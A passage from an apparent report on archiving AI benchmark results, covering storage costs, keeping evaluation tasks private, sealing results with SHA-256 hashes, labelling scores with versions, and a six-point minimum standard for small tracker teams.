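Storing results costs much less than producing them again. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the tests in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and their estimate excludes AI agents, repeated runs and failed attempts, which would add far more. METR makes about 1,000 runs per model, so if each log takes five megabytes, the logs for 33 models would take up 165 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

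Staff time is a more serious problem. Filling in nine fields for every score is tedious, and a team that has to complete all of them may stop publishing small results. Batzner and colleagues therefore accept incomplete records, as long as missing settings are marked. A record marked "temperature unknown" is still useful, whereas one that lists the default as if it were confirmed may be wrong.

#### The tasks have to stay private

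Developers may train on any tasks that a tracker publishes. METR has therefore published only 34 of its 228 tasks, each with a request not to train on it, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Epoch has released 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems.

A tracker can still publish the result of each run without the text of the task, but descriptive task names would reveal what the tasks cover. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the public list of topics was enough to help a laboratory aim its training at the 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours. Random identifiers would hide the topics, but outsiders then couldn't tell whether a replacement task was easier than the one it replaced.

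A benchmark's publisher could also release tasks after it stops using them. The US Federal Reserve Board has a similar delay for the projections its economists write before each meeting on interest rates, which become public five years later, according to the Philadelphia Fed. The delay hardly matters to someone studying past decisions.

A tracker should set a release date for each task rather than for each version of the suite. TH1.1 still uses 155 of METR's original 170 tasks, some in modified form. Publishing the original suite once TH1.1 replaced it would have exposed two thirds of the tasks in TH1.1.

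In the meantime, a tracker can put the tasks, answer keys, code and runs into one file and calculate its hash, a kind of checksum. It can publish the hash at once and keep the file private. When it releases the file years later, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the file has not changed.

The method has weaknesses that a tracker should plan for:

- A hash shows that a file hasn't changed since, but the file could have been wrong from the start.
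- A dishonest publisher could seal several versions and later open the most flattering one. Numbering the hashes and publishing them on a fixed schedule makes this visible.
- If the sealed file contains only one score, an outsider can work it out by hashing every possible score. Adding a long random number to the file prevents this.
- If the tracker loses the file, the hash is worthless, so a second organisation should hold a copy.

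The hash also needs a trustworthy date. The research repository Zenodo lists the St. Louis Fed's *Economic data and publications as snapshots in time* (2005) with a version label, a hash and the publication date 27 May 2005. Zenodo didn't open until 2013, so that can't be the upload date. It is presumably the date of the talk, entered by hand. The hash uses MD5, an old method, and people can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. A tracker should use a newer method such as SHA-256.

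#### People will quote old figures

Deleting the old series would make it harder to find out where a figure came from. It wouldn't stop people from quoting superseded figures, because the numbers are already in news reports and papers. METR itself quoted a superseded figure for GPT-5's horizon on its own page.

A tracker should show current data unless a user asks for past data. The St. Louis Fed's system does this by returning today's values when a request has no date. The tracker should also attach the version to every number, because "GPT-5: 138 minutes (TH1)" is much harder to misuse than "GPT-5: 138 minutes".

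NCRI follows good practice by putting its newest scores in a column with the version in its name, `ncri15_2`. But the `ncri_display` column still contains version 15.0, so an old program that reads it keeps working and returns superseded scores without warning. Every column name should have included a version from the start.

### A minimum standard

A team of two or three people could meet the following standard without special software.

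1. **Save the whole table every time it changes.** A plain text file with the date in its name is enough. Nobody edits a saved file afterwards, and corrections go into a new one.
2. **Give every score its context.** Each row has the exact model, its release date, the score and its interval, the versions of the tasks, scoring code and test software, the main settings, the date of the run, the date of publication, and "yes" or "no" for backcast. Unknown entries say "unknown".
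3. **List old and new values in the changelog.** A short program can produce the list by comparing two saved files, and a person adds the reason for each change.
4. **Keep every run.** If the tasks are private, publish the results under random identifiers and seal the rest with a hash.
5. **Put a copy somewhere else.** A research repository that records upload dates is suitable, and so is another tracker. Epoch AI already republishes METR's horizons, which is how a copy of the March 2026 values came to exist outside METR. The licence should allow anyone to do this.
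6. **Test models before they disappear.** When a developer announces a withdrawal, run the model on the current tasks and on any that are nearly ready.

The first item is the most urgent because a table that nobody saved may be impossible to recover. Even ALFRED, a well-funded archive, usually has vintages of a series only from the day the St. Louis Fed added it to FRED. A team with only an hour to spare should save today's table and send a copy to someone else.

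Once a year, the team can ask an outsider to rebuild the table as it stood twelve months earlier, using only public files, and to work out when one simple signal rule first gave a warning. Any cells the outsider can't fill show which records to add to the archive.
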